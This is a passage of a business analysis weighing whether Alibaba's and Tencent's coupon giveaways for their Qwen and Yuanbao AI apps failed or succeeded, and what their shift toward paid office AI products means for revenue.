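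The companies would need to sell about 420,000 seats at 198 yuan a month for a year to take in 1 billion yuan, before paying for computing or staff. Large customers can take half a year to approve a purchase, and some may decide to build their own tools. One carmaker tried all three products and found it easier than expected to make an office assistant with AI programming tools.

The advertising could therefore repeat a problem from February, when companies paid for trials without knowing how many people would become paying customers. A business contract provides a clearer test because the customer has to decide whether to renew.

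### Did the giveaways fail, or had they done their work?

The move towards office products could mean that the giveaways failed. The companies may have learned that people would take a free drink or a few yuan but would not bring in enough money afterwards, and so looked for customers who would. Tencent fits this explanation best. It cut spending on Yuanbao after the app fell short of expectations, and it built WorkBuddy's audience through WeChat, whose reach did not depend on the February envelopes.

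Alternatively, the giveaways may have achieved their purpose by the spring. Once many millions of people had ordered through Qwen, Alibaba had less reason to pay for more first orders and could concentrate on bringing customers back. It kept developing the consumer app. By autumn, Qwen covered more than 20 kinds of service, and in October Alibaba released Qwen Go!, a personal assistant that carries out multi-step tasks across different platforms, according to 饶.

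The timing of Alibaba's reorganisation does not show whether the money was well spent. The company announced it in March, the same month the last coupons expired, before it could know how many people would still be using Qwen in the summer. Demand for AI that carries out longer tasks was also growing quickly that spring. Gordon describes Chinese technology companies holding workshops to help people install OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on their own devices. Alibaba may have shifted its focus to office work because it saw a better opportunity there, whatever it thought of the coupons.

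The second reading is more convincing for Alibaba than for Tencent, because Qwen kept a much larger share of its new users, and the coupons got them used to ordering through the app, which Alibaba could eventually charge for. But this reading explains only why Alibaba stopped paying for first orders. To earn a financial return, Alibaba would need people to keep placing orders through Qwen that they would not have placed on Taobao, and it has not published a figure for such orders.
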